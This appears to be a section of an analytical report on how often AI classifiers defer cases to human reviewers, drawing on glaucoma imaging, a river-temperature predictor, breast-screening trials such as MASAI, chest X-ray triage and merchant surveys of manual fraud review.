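Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, found it hard in practice to set a deferral rate by choosing costs, although in theory a firm's choice of costs determines the rate. They used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They tested seven methods with the same basic network design. In two, the model learns to defer during training, with "defer" as an extra answer that has its own cost. The other five estimate the model's uncertainty and defer images whose uncertainty is above a cut-off.

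The researchers trained ten models for each learned method, varying the cost settings to aim for deferral rates from 0% to 100%. Small changes in the settings caused large changes in the rate, and high rates were very difficult to achieve. As deferrals increased, accuracy on the remaining images rose at first, but began to fall at a deferral rate of about 15% for one method and 40% for the other. One method had learned to defer mostly glaucoma images, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

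Three of the five uncertainty methods became steadily more accurate as they deferred more. Wundram and Baumgartner conclude that such methods are a promising alternative and, unlike learned deferral, aren't sensitive to the deferral cost. But the methods could be very sensitive to the cut-off. A small change sometimes made a model defer every image, and for one method the useful cut-offs differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. When many cases have nearly the same score, a cut-off defers almost all of them or almost none, much as the shop's threshold either included or excluded its whole middle group. A deferral rate could therefore jump after routine retraining even if the cases and the business policy stayed the same.

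### One predictor on the Columbia River

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* keeps one predictor fixed and varies the deferral rule, the costs, the reviewer and the site. The predictor uses weather and river-flow readings to estimate whether the Columbia River at The Dalles is above 18°C, a temperature that can harm migrating salmon. It was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days. For illustration, the researchers set the cost of an expert review at 1, a false alarm at 3 and a missed warm day at 100.

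| Deferral rule | Reviewer | Days deferred | Cost per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, but alarms allow for the costs | None | 0% | 0.596 |
| Chow's rule | Always right | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| Learned estimate of the risk of error | Always right | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Learned estimate, assuming a perfect reviewer | Right 70% of the time | 44.0% | 1.994 |
| Learned estimate, allowing for reviewer errors | Right 70% of the time | 36.8% | 1.563 |

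The learned estimate ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but it deferred 13 percentage points more of the days than Chow's rule and cost more. At these prices, a day predicted to be safe should go to an expert if the chance of a mistake exceeds 1%. The learned estimate was trained on only 1,195 past days, including about 98 errors, which is very little data for estimating risks that small.

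The researchers then raised the penalty for a missed warm day from 1 to 500. The learned rule's deferral rate rose from 1.7% to 44.0%, where it leveled off. The study's penalty figures imply that the predictor made 30 misses and 58 false alarms and labeled about 42% of the days safe. At 44%, the rule was apparently deferring all of those days plus a few doubtful alarms. Only a day labeled safe can be a miss, so raising the penalty further did not increase deferrals.

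Calibration mattered more here than in the image experiments. With a deliberately overconfident predictor, Chow's rule cost 1.478 a day, compared with 0.566 for the learned estimate. Rabanser and Papernot compare confidence scores at the same coverage, so only the order of the cases matters. Chow's rule uses a fixed threshold, so the values of the scores matter too. A firm can therefore mostly ignore calibration if it fills a fixed number of review slots, but not if it uses a cost-based threshold.

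Across 12 ordinary predictors, the learned estimate beat Chow's rule on six. A simple recalibration of confidence that accounted for the penalties for the two types of error also beat it on six. The extra signals in the learned estimate therefore added little beyond recalibration.

Review also lowered accuracy unless the reviewer was very accurate. The predictor was right on 93.05% of the days that the learned rule deferred, slightly above its overall average, because the rule defers based on how serious a mistake would be rather than how likely it is. Final accuracy fell to 91.3% with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time and rose to 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time. The reviewers were simulated and made mistakes at random, whereas a real expert would probably make more mistakes on difficult days.

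When experts reviewed a fixed share of days, the best way to choose those days was a separate model trained on the raw readings if the share was 5–10%, Chow's rule at 15–20%, and another confidence-based rule at 30–50%.

Some of the deferrals may have occurred because the researchers withheld the date from the predictor so that it would rely on environmental readings. A model given only the month was right 94.1% of the time, more often than the full predictor. The researchers didn't test deferral with the month included, but adding it might well have spared the experts some work.

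### Unfamiliar cases

Rabanser and Papernot tested distribution shift by rotating, slanting and moving the two-moons points, by corrupting photographs with effects such as blur and fog, and by testing a cancer detector on images from a different hospital. The gap grew with the severity of the shift. The models were often confident and wrong, so deferring the least confident cases no longer left only easy ones.

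The Columbia River predictor's error rate rose from about 7% at its original site to between 34% and 83% at ten other river stations. Chow's rule still deferred only 8% to 36% of days at those stations, compared with 31% at the original site. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* also tested a check that measures how far new readings lie from the training data. It flagged every day at every station, which raised the deferral rate to 100%. Deferring every day had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, assuming perfect reviewers with unlimited time, but the check didn't identify which days were risky.

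Milder shifts do less damage. When Maganti applied the vessel-tracing model to two other collections of retinal images, the overlap between its tracings and the correct ones fell by 6.5 points, but its uncertainty still separated wrong pixels from right ones more than 83% of the time. Wundram and Baumgartner found that blurring the glaucoma images changed deferral little for most of their seven methods, but only two worked as expected when noise was added. One learned method sometimes deferred less often when the penalty for deferring was reduced. On photographs from a different camera, no model classified well enough for a deferral test to be worthwhile.

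### From a curve to a business

All the rates in the Columbia River table come from the same predictor and the same days, so the researchers know their choice of settings caused the differences. An outsider who saw only the 44% rate couldn't tell what caused it.

The experiments give good evidence that larger models, better ranking and less noise can raise the accuracy-coverage curve. Whether a firm then defers fewer cases depends on what is keeping its deferral rate up. If the firm always fills a fixed review quota, these improvements won't lower the rate. To find the cause in its own case, the camera shop could run the new model on a random half of its orders, with the same tolerance for errors and no quota, and compare the two review queues. If the new model's queue is no shorter, the shop could next buy the delivery records or suspend the €1,000 rule for another random half.

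## Clinical trials and screening programmes: medical triage

Researchers have already run an experiment in breast screening much like the one suggested for the camera shop. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). In Sweden, researchers randomly chose half the women in a trial, let an AI system decide which of their mammograms needed a second reading, and followed both groups for two years.

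### The MASAI trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Only 172 opted out, and software randomly assigned the other 105,934 to screening with or without AI.

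In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the AI group, the commercial system Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score, and for scores of 8 or more they could turn on marks over suspicious areas after looking at the images unaided. In both groups, they could take a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

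| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Examinations taken to a consensus meeting | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
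| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found.

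The trial's main aim was to check that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly met that aim. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because that range includes an increase, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) goes too far in presenting the 12% as an established reduction. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, but most of the gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, as there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of those 76 would presumably have been found at a later round anyway, and a few might never have caused harm.

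### Why the workload fell by 44%

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, and the protocol explains almost all of this reduction. It required one reading of every woman's images and a second for the 3,800 examinations (7.2%) that the AI scored 10 and the 368 it failed to score. Adding two readings for each of the 2,023 consensus meetings gives a total of 61,257 readings, nine more than the trial recorded.

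If the AI had sent no scans to a second reader, the reduction would have been 48%. Even an AI that made no mistakes could not have exceeded that, because a radiologist had to read every scan. MASAI's deferral rate is 100% if a deferral means that a person reads the scan, and about 7% if it means that a second person does. Neither figure measures how many scans the AI could have decided alone.

The 7% is also a poor measure of the AI's confidence. The developer calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of examinations would get each one, so a 10 means that an examination is among the riskiest, not that the AI is unsure about it. MASAI's rule therefore works much like a review quota, and an improved version of the AI with the same calibration would send roughly the same share of examinations to two readers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*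 compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. The share of these cancers scoring below 10 halved, but a programme using MASAI's rule would not do less double reading.

### If nobody read the low scores

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues break down the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group by risk score. Their counts let us estimate what would have happened under other rules.

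| Examinations that a radiologist reads | Share read | Screen-detected cancers left unread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them (the trial's rule) | 100% | 0 of 244 |
| Scores of 8 to 10, and any without a score | 23.8% | 6 of 244 (2.5%) |
| Scores of 10, and any without a score | 8.0% | 36 of 244 (14.8%) |

The same AI, screening the same women, could have had a deferral rate of 8%, 24% or 100%. Radiologists read about 5,000 examinations scored 1 to 7 for each cancer they found among them. At 50 examinations an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, this takes 100 hours. By Chow's rule, these readings are worthwhile only if avoiding a missed cancer at that screening is worth more than 100 hours of a radiologist's time. A health service could reasonably decide either way, and a more accurate AI wouldn't settle that decision unless it changed the number of cancers in the group.

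The decision is easier for examinations with scores of 8 or 9. Radiologists read 212 of them for each cancer, which takes about four hours, and few programmes would want to stop reading them. If the law allowed any cut-off, radiologists in a programme like this one would probably end up reading closer to 24% of examinations than 8%.

The six cancers may understate the loss, because a lone reader who knows a scan is low-risk might overlook something. Norwegian data suggest the understatement is small. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers 1,254 cancers, of which 135 had AI scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists caught only 26 of these at screening, or 2.7% of all the cancers they caught. The other 109 were interval cancers that the radiologists had missed too, so leaving those images unread would have changed nothing for these women.

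Reading low-risk scans also does some harm, because it leads to further tests for women who don't have cancer. In the interim Swedish data, radiologists recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, of whom 36 had cancer and 404 did not.

Lång and colleagues kept a radiologist on every scan partly because having a person make the final decision met established medicolegal requirements, while the legal position of an AI reading alone was uncertain. This is a business threshold, specifically a matter of authority. Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists for each examination, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, so no mammogram there can go unread by a radiologist, however accurate the AI is. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun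 to use AI in screening. If they keep MASAI's rule, a person will read every mammogram until the rule changes.

### Letting AI clear the scan

In a Spanish study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, the AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the AI alone handled about two-thirds of examinations. Compared with standard double reading, this approach found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women. The AI could still have missed cancers in the mammograms it cleared, because radiologists using AI support could have found enough extra cancers in the remaining third to more than make up for them.

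A Dutch team tested a rule much closer to the deferral rule in the theory, in which the AI decides only when it is confident. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that the team used 41,469 old examinations from Utrecht, choosing the thresholds on half of the women and testing them on the other half. The AI was confident about 38% of examinations and would have cleared or recalled those women itself. The other 62% would have gone to two radiologists. Detection was almost the same as with double reading (6.6 against 6.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations), and so was the recall rate.

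The AI would handle two-thirds of mammograms in Spain, 38% in the Netherlands, and none in MASAI. The Dutch AI may have been weaker, but the rules differ too much for the comparison to show this. Sarah Verboom, who led the Dutch study, notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, a preference that could by itself keep the deferral rate at 100%.

The range is even wider for chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies in which AI sorted normal scans from abnormal ones. The share that the AI could clear ran from 15.0% to 99.8%. The first, third, fourth and fifth rows below come from that review, and the second comes from *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026).

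| Setting | Scans | Share cleared by AI | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preventive check-ups, Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 of 260,348 abnormal scans |
| Five NHS hospital sites, UK | 63,083 | 20% | 31 clinically significant findings |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 abnormal scans |
| Several sites, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal scans |
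| Hospitals, Netherlands | 1,670 | 53.0% | 18 of 225 abnormal scans |

The Indian system had by far the lowest deferral rate, 0.2%, but it missed a third of the abnormal scans. Much of the remaining variation depends on who had the X-ray. Vasilev and colleagues found that the AI was much better at recognising normal scans in the general population than in hospital patients, and that this difference in population explained why the studies disagreed. Year of publication made no significant difference, although 11 studies are too few to rule out steady improvement.

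The Moscow and NHS studies both report serious errors in 0.05% of all scans, but among the scans that the AI cleared, the serious error rate was about 0.09% in Moscow and 0.25% in the NHS. The rate among cleared scans presumably matters more to a patient whose X-ray no doctor will read.

The two deferral rates also have different causes. In Moscow, the AI sent 45% of scans to a radiologist. Vasilev's *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* reports that the researchers had tuned it for maximum sensitivity, and that "not normal" included age-related changes, congenital features and traces of past surgery. The review's figures imply that every deferred scan was abnormal in this broad sense. Zero false alarms in half a million scans is hard to believe, and rounding may hide a hundred or more. But if the figure is even roughly right, a better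 model would still defer about 45%. The rate could fall only if somebody decided that age-related changes in a healthy 70-year-old don't need a radiologist.

In the NHS study, the AI ran silently alongside normal care and labelled 80% of X-rays abnormal. The published accuracy figures imply that radiologists reported only about 47% as abnormal. A perfect model using the same definitions would therefore lower the deferral rate by about 33 percentage points, so the model's errors account for much of the current rate. If hospitals adopted better versions and let them clear scans, a flat rate over the next five years would be surprising.

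Companies also set the cut-off differently for each customer. Oxipit, which sells an autonomous chest X-ray system called ChestLink, first runs the system on a customer's past X-rays to find what share of normal scans it can identify with high certainty. Oxipit says ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. Many places still limit this kind of use by law. The Moscow researchers concluded that regulators would have to change the rules before AI could legitimately clear scans alone.

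### Facts that the image leaves out

Radiologists recalled some women with normal-looking mammograms because the women had reported a symptom, such as a lump. In the interim MASAI data, symptoms prompted 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9, but only 11 of the 416 among women who scored 10. Transpara scored only the images, so reported symptoms didn't affect its scores. A programme could solve this cheaply by asking every woman about symptoms and sending anyone who reports one to a radiologist, whatever her score.

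Other missing facts are harder to get. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases (69%), the radiologists could see no sign of cancer even in retrospect. Some of these tumours may not have existed yet, or may have been too small or well hidden to show up. Sending such a mammogram to a second radiologist would not help, because the missing information would have to come from another kind of scan or a later appointment.

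Better models don't seem to have helped much with interval cancers either. The newer Transpara version, which did better on cancers found at screening, gave 44.5% of interval cancers a score of 10, against 45.0% for the older version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* also compares several AI systems on data from the Norwegian programme, by how often each gives a cancer case a higher score than a cancer-free one. Four results fall between 92.1% and 92.8%, and the paper suggests that accuracy may have reached a plateau. This could reflect a limit in the images or weaknesses that the systems share. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that Google's system could detect 25% of interval cancers in British data, so the images contained at least some information that radiologists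 had not used.

An image can also be too poor to read. This was rare in MASAI, where radiologists asked for new images for technical reasons in 0.1% of examinations in each group. It is a more familiar problem in diabetic eye screening, in which a camera photographs the retina to look for damage from diabetes. Small pupils and cataracts can leave the photograph too dark or blurred to grade. Suppose that 12 in every 100 patients have an ungradable photograph, and that a second photograph, taken after drops have widened the pupils, is readable for 9 of them. A clinic that sends every patient with an ungradable photograph to an eye doctor would then refer 3 of these patients instead of 12, with no change to the AI. With a more accurate AI but no drops, it would still refer all 12.

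### When radiologists disagree

AI may defer some scans because radiologists disagree about them, leaving no clear answer to learn, but such disagreement seems too rare to be the main reason radiologists still read every examination. In MASAI, radiologists took 3.7% of examinations to a consensus meeting without AI and 3.8% with it, although Lång and colleagues had worried that AI marks and the anxiety of reading alone would lead to many more meetings. These figures are a rough measure of disagreement and probably understate it, since the second reader could see what the first had decided.

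Disagreement between radiologists matters more among the cancers that AI would miss. In the Norwegian sample, 69 of the cancers found at screening had AI scores below 10. For 21 of these, only one of the two radiologists had picked out the case for discussion. The Dutch strategy would have missed one cancer that radiologists had found, and the first radiologist had seen nothing suspicious there either. A programme that compares AI with double reading holds the AI to a standard that a single radiologist often doesn't meet.

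Radiologists also disagreed with the AI, and this was probably useful at the highest risk scores. Under MASAI's protocol, they were supposed to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the interim data, 490 women were in this group, and radiologists recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. If the AI had recalled all 490 automatically, total recalls would have risen by 35%. The case for letting the AI act alone is much stronger for clearing women than for recalling them.

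Label noise is a bigger problem for chest X-rays than for mammograms, because a biopsy usually settles whether a woman has breast cancer, while the recorded answer for an X-ray is often just a radiologist's report. In the NHS study, software had to turn those reports into labels, and about 750 of the scans that the AI called normal had an "abnormal" label. Storey and colleagues excluded 412 labelling errors before experts reviewed the discrepant cases, and the experts then found 31 clinically significant misses. A hospital that set its threshold by the raw labels would think the AI far more dangerous than it was and would defer more scans than it needed to.

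### Testing the cut-off itself

A cut-off that works in one place may not work in another. When Google's mammography AI ran at 12 NHS sites without affecting care, the incoming cases differed enough from the earlier data that researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. MASAI may have had a milder version of this problem, since 7.2% of examinations scored 10 instead of the intended 10%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools a decade of studies and concludes that a programme can't rely on average accuracy figures without checking the AI on its own patients.

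MASAI gives unusually good evidence about what happens to women under one rule, because the trial assigned women to it at random. It can't show where the share of scans read by people would settle if programmes could choose the cut-off, because the trial never varied it. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could run newer algorithms on them. Those tests would show how many more scans a 2026 model could clear with the same number of missed cancers, but not how radiologists would behave if they saw only the difficult scans, or how women would feel about a result that no doctor had checked.

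England has just begun a much larger trial, which is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). With that many women, researchers could randomly assign screening centres to different cut-offs, including one below which no human reads the scan, and compare interval cancers two years later.

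## Merchant surveys: manual review of orders for fraud

Breast-screening programmes often have to have a radiologist read every scan, but online shops can mostly choose which orders a person checks. Visa, its subsidiary Cybersource and the Merchant Risk Council (MRC), a trade association for payments and fraud professionals, regularly survey merchants about that choice. In late 2025, the average merchant checked 21% of its orders by hand, according to Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026). The North American figure for 2009 was 20%.

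### From the score to the chargeback

Most shops run several automatic checks before a person sees an order. In Cybersource's *Online Fraud Benchmark Report* (2017), a survey of 466 US and Canadian businesses, 88% checked the card's security code, 82% verified the billing address, and 51% used a scoring model specific to their company. Orders with scores in a middle band, like the Stripe payment that scored 68, then go to an analyst. In 2011, reviewers consulted an average of 4.2 systems and information sources, up from 3.7 in 2009, according to a Cybersource press release.

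A reviewer who approves an order placed with a stolen card usually learns of the mistake from a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the shop. The chargeback can come weeks or months after the order, because the cardholder has to notice the charge first. The model therefore trains on old fraud, and reviewers rarely get feedback while they still remember the order. They may never find out that they rejected an honest customer.

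### Which merchants, and which question?

The published review rates, which seem to fall from 29% to 21%, don't all measure the same thing. For 2010, Dark Reading's *Visa eCommerce Fraud Report A Mixed Bag* gives a North American rate of 17%, while Cybersource gives 24%. The two figures are consistent because only 72% of merchants reviewed any orders that year, according to the payments magazine Digital Transactions. The average was 24% among those merchants and 17% when the others are counted as zero.

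The 29% figure comes from PYMNTS's undated article *Online Fraud’s Biggest Problem* and covers only the 83% of merchants that review orders. The table gives the North American figures both for merchants that review orders and for all merchants. The last three figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the share of merchants that review orders.

| North America | Merchants that review | All merchants |
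| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | – | 20% |
| 2010 | 24% | 17% |
| 2011 | 27% | 20% |
| Undated | 29% | 24% |
| Autumn 2016 | 25% | 20% |

The rate moved around, but it was 20% in both 2009 and 2016. That looks like a plateau.

The worldwide series starts with Cybersource's *2021 Global Fraud Report* (2021), which also gives a figure for 2019, and continues with Cybersource's *Global fraud and payments report 2022* (2022) and *2023 Global Ecommerce Payments And Fraud Report* (2023). The later figures come from Visa's *2024 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2024), *2025 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2025) and the 2026 edition.

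| Worldwide survey | Merchants surveyed | Orders reviewed | Reviewed orders declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | – | 25% | 12% |
| Spring 2021 | 650 | 20% | 17% |
| Late 2021 | 1,060 | 18% | 12% |
| Late 2022 | 1,072 | 19% | 15% |
| Late 2023 | 1,166 | 25% | – |
| Late 2024 | 1,082 | 23% | 19% |
| Late 2025 | 1,278 | 21% | 18% |

The jump from 19% to 25% in 2023 probably comes from changes to the survey. Until then, Cybersource asked merchants what percentage of orders they screened by hand. Visa revised the survey for the 2024 report. In the 2025 and 2026 reports, the question is what percentage of all orders merchants screen, with separate answers for software and people, which may encourage respondents to give each method a sizable share. The number of MRC members in the sample rose from 57 to 147 that year, but this should have lowered the average, because members review very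 few orders.

Since then the rate has fallen by two points a year, and Visa describes the fall since 2024 as statistically significant. Part of the latest drop may come from the sample, which Visa shifted towards Europe and Latin America. A year earlier, merchants in those regions reviewed 21% of orders, compared with 25% in North America and 24% in Asia-Pacific, and about three-quarters of the merchants who answered the question were in North America or Asia-Pacific. If the new sample was split evenly between the two pairs of regions, that change alone would lower the average by almost a point. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, however, the number of MRC members fell from 147 to 70, which would have raised the average and hidden some of that year's decline.

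The two distortions may roughly cancel out, so a slow decline since 2023 is likely. If it continued at the same proportional pace, merchants would review about 15% of orders in late 2029. But the worldwide rate also fell by seven points between 2019 and late 2021, then stopped falling. North American merchants reviewed 25% of orders in the late 2024 survey, no less than in 2016 on either basis. Over 15 years, the evidence favors a plateau over a decline.

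### What an 18% decline rate implies

Merchants approve about four in five of the orders they review. The approval rate alone can't show whether they review more orders than they need to, although Cybersource took the 89% approved by North American reviewers in 2016 as a sign that they did. Under the cost rule, the shop that pays $4 for a review and $80 for a mistake should review any order with more than a 5% chance of fraud. Good reviewers would approve about 95 out of 100 orders near that threshold. An average approval rate of 82% or 89% is compatible with that threshold and many others, because the average doesn't measure how risky the least suspicious order in the queue was.

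The value of the reviews depends on what the software would have done without them. Suppose the shop spends $400 to review 100 orders and declines 18, and the software would have accepted them all. Each fraud stopped saves $80, and each honest customer turned away costs $80, so the reviews pay for themselves only if at least 12 of the 18 declined orders were fraudulent. If the software would have refused all 100, the reviewers could have saved up to 82 sales, worth far more than the $400 spent on review.

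Data from 2011 give some evidence of how often reviewers are right. Merchants that year approved about 75% of the orders they reviewed, and about 6% of reviewed orders turned out to be fraudulent, according to Digital Transactions. If the 6% includes orders that reviewers refused, most of the refused orders came from honest customers. If it covers only fraudulent orders that reviewers approved, they were wrong about at least 6% of the orders they reviewed. Either way, their error rate was at least 6%, which would lower the example shop's threshold from 95% to 89% or less.

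Reviewers also seem to make most of the rejections. North American merchants rejected 2.9% of domestic orders in 2016. That year, 79% of merchants reviewed orders manually, and on average they reviewed 25% of their orders and rejected 11% of those. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers rejected about 2.2% of all orders, which is about three-quarters of all rejections. This estimate is rough, since averages across merchants don't multiply exactly, but it suggests that many merchants let software accept an order and want a person to reject one.

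The review rate doesn't seem to follow risk very closely. In Visa's *online fraud report 2016*, Latin American merchants reviewed 28% of orders and approved 57% of those, while merchants in the US and Canada reviewed 25% and approved 89%. Reviewers in Latin America thus refused about four times as large a share of the orders they reviewed, yet the review rates were nearly the same. Habit or staffing could produce that pattern more easily than a common risk threshold could.

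### Large merchants that review 3% of orders

In the late 2024 survey, MRC members reviewed 3% of their orders by hand, and other large merchants reviewed 26%. The year before, the figures were 4% and 28%. Both groups could buy the same commercial software, so the limits of current models probably don't explain why the typical large merchant reviews 26%.

Visa found that members had lower rejection rates, lower fraud rates and fewer false alarms than other large merchants, so they don't appear to keep their rate low by refusing more customers or letting more fraud through. They screened 86% of orders with software, compared with 44% for the others. Members also used about twice as many conventional fraud-detection tools as non-members in the late 2022 survey, and they probably have more specialised staff. Their advantage doesn't seem to come from the newest products, since 32% of members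 in the 2026 report used or planned to use generative AI against fraud, compared with 82% of other large merchants.

This is only a rough test of tools and staffing, because the groups also sell different things. Members are more likely to sell digital goods, and a shop that delivers a game within seconds has little time to review the order. Also, only 52 members answered the question in 2024. But the differences in what the groups sell would have to be very large to explain a gap of 23 points.

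The relationship between merchant size and review rate is less consistent. In 2016, North American merchants with less than $5 million in online revenue sent 47% of orders to review. The rate was 28% for those with $5 million to $25 million, 10% for those with $25 million to $100 million, and 8% for those with more. In late 2024, the gap worldwide was much smaller, with small merchants reviewing 27% of orders, medium-sized ones 24% and large ones 22%.

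The surveys average review rates over merchants rather than orders, so the deferral rate over all online orders could be less than half the headline figure. For example, if four shops had online revenues of $2 million, $15 million, $60 million and $300 million, and the 2016 review rates for their size, their average review rate would be 23%. If they also had the same average order value, people would review only 9% of their combined orders.

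### Fraudsters who adapt

Fraudsters adapt to the checks that catch them. Digital Transactions attributed the 6% fraud rate among reviewed orders in 2011, up from a historical 4% or 5%, to criminals getting better at evading reviewers' criteria. A Cybersource manager quoted in American Banker's *Online Fraud Costs Rose In 2011, But Incidents Fell, Visa Unit Says* said that fraudulent orders increasingly resembled real ones, though they still averaged $250, compared with $150 for valid orders.

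The types of fraud that merchants face also change quickly. Between 2019 and 2021, disputes by genuine customers rose from fifth to first among the attacks that merchants reported, and card testing, in which thieves try out stolen card numbers, rose from fourth to second. By late 2023, abuse of refunds and discounts ranked first. A model trained on one year's fraud could easily be less confident in classifying the next year's.

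The pandemic is a partial test of whether new fraud is the main thing keeping the review rate up. If it were, the rate should have risen, because about three-quarters of merchants told Cybersource in 2021 that fraud attempts had increased. Instead, the rate fell from 25% to 20%. Reviewers declined a larger share of the orders they checked, so they still refused about 3% of all orders. Many shops had far more online orders, and a review team of fixed size would check a smaller share of them and concentrate on the most suspicious. Fraudsters' adaptation may explain why better models don't shrink the review queue much over a decade, but staffing seems to have mattered more during the pandemic.

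### Customers who dispute genuine purchases

First-party misuse, also called friendly fraud, occurs when customers dispute charges for purchases they made. Some want free goods, and others don't recognise the shop's name on their card statement. Merchants attributed 16% of fraud disputes to this misuse in late 2021, 20% in 2023 and 2024, and 17% in 2025. These figures are estimates, because merchants were asked what share they "believe" to be misuse, and they have a labelling problem because they can't identify every case.

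The resulting label noise is probably too small to fill the queue. In the 2026 report, the average merchant found that 3.5% of the orders it accepted were fraudulent. If 17% of those were actually genuine purchases, about 0.6% of accepted orders are mislabeled. In the example shop, this would lower the model's confidence on the middle group from 0.97 to about 0.964, still above the 0.95 threshold. The noise could matter much more for products or regions where disputes are common.

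Review before shipping does little to stop this kind of fraud, because the buyer is the cardholder and the order passes every check. Merchants can contest the dispute afterwards, and 83% submit what card networks call compelling evidence, such as a delivery address or a record of the customer's device. A successful challenge could also correct the label. But merchants won fewer than 20% of fraud disputes, according to Visa's 2024 report, so many wrong labels presumably stay in the records.

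### Facts that the bank holds

A bank knows how a customer usually spends, and a card network can see the same card at many shops, but a merchant may have only one order to judge from. In 2016, 27% of North American merchants used shared lists of known offenders, and 23% used data on purchases across several merchants. In late 2025, 80% of merchants in Visa's survey struggled with at least one of five data and technology problems, including access to relevant data. MRC members were far more likely than other merchants to report problems with data access, yet they review few orders, so lack of data can't by itself explain the high review rates elsewhere.

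Surveys of UK merchants provide a longer test. A system called 3-D Secure lets the bank check the customer's identity and makes the bank, not the shop, liable for fraud. The shop gains information it lacked and loses less money if it accepts a fraudulent order. Out-Law's *Online merchants still rely on manual fraud checks* reports that 25% of UK merchants used such systems in 2005 and another 29% expected to adopt them the next year. UK merchants then checked 19% of orders by hand. The rate was 20% in 2010 and about 25% in a survey of 200 merchants described in Cybersource's *New UK eCommerce Report Helps Retailers Optimise Order Acceptance* (2013). Fraud might have increased enough to offset the benefit, but there is no sign that bank checks eliminated manual review.

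Merchants sometimes lack information about an order partly because they choose not to ask for it. In 2016, 49% of North American merchants worried that 3-D Secure would annoy customers, and 18% didn't adopt it for that reason. Those 18% could have obtained a fact that would have settled some orders, but they judged that asking for it would lose them too many sales.

### Budgets, staff and automation

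Most merchants want to do less manual review. In 2021, 12% planned to eliminate it and 53% wanted to reduce it but expected to always have some. Another 18% intended to review orders only to enforce business policies, such as a limit of one PlayStation 5 per customer. A more accurate fraud model wouldn't remove those reviews. In the next two surveys, 60% and 63% planned to reduce or eliminate review. Meanwhile, the review rate went from 20% to 18%, then to 19%.

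The average review rate was still 27% in a 2015 North American benchmark cited in Visa's *CyberSource Brings Real-Time Fraud Analytics to Merchants*. In 2011, 75% of merchants had expected to add no review staff the following year. Online sales were growing, and if a shop reviewed the same number of orders every year while its sales grew by 10% annually, a 27% review rate would fall to 18% in four years. Merchants must have hired more people than they expected, or their reviewers worked faster. Review's share of fraud budgets did fall, from 52% in 2011 to 36% in 2021, although the later figure also includes some other administrative staff.

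The share of merchants whose top priority in fraud management is to minimise costs rose from 10% in the 2024 report to 29% in the 2026 report, and 52% now expect spending on fraud staff to stay flat or fall over two years. Use of several AI tools fell slightly in the latest survey, so the recent fall in manual review didn't coincide with a large increase in automation. The average fraud rate among accepted orders rose from 3.0% to 3.5%, and more merchants reported turning away honest customers. The change in the sample could explain some of these increases. But if the figures are right, merchants may have cut review partly by tolerating more mistakes, and the lower review rate isn't good evidence that models have improved.

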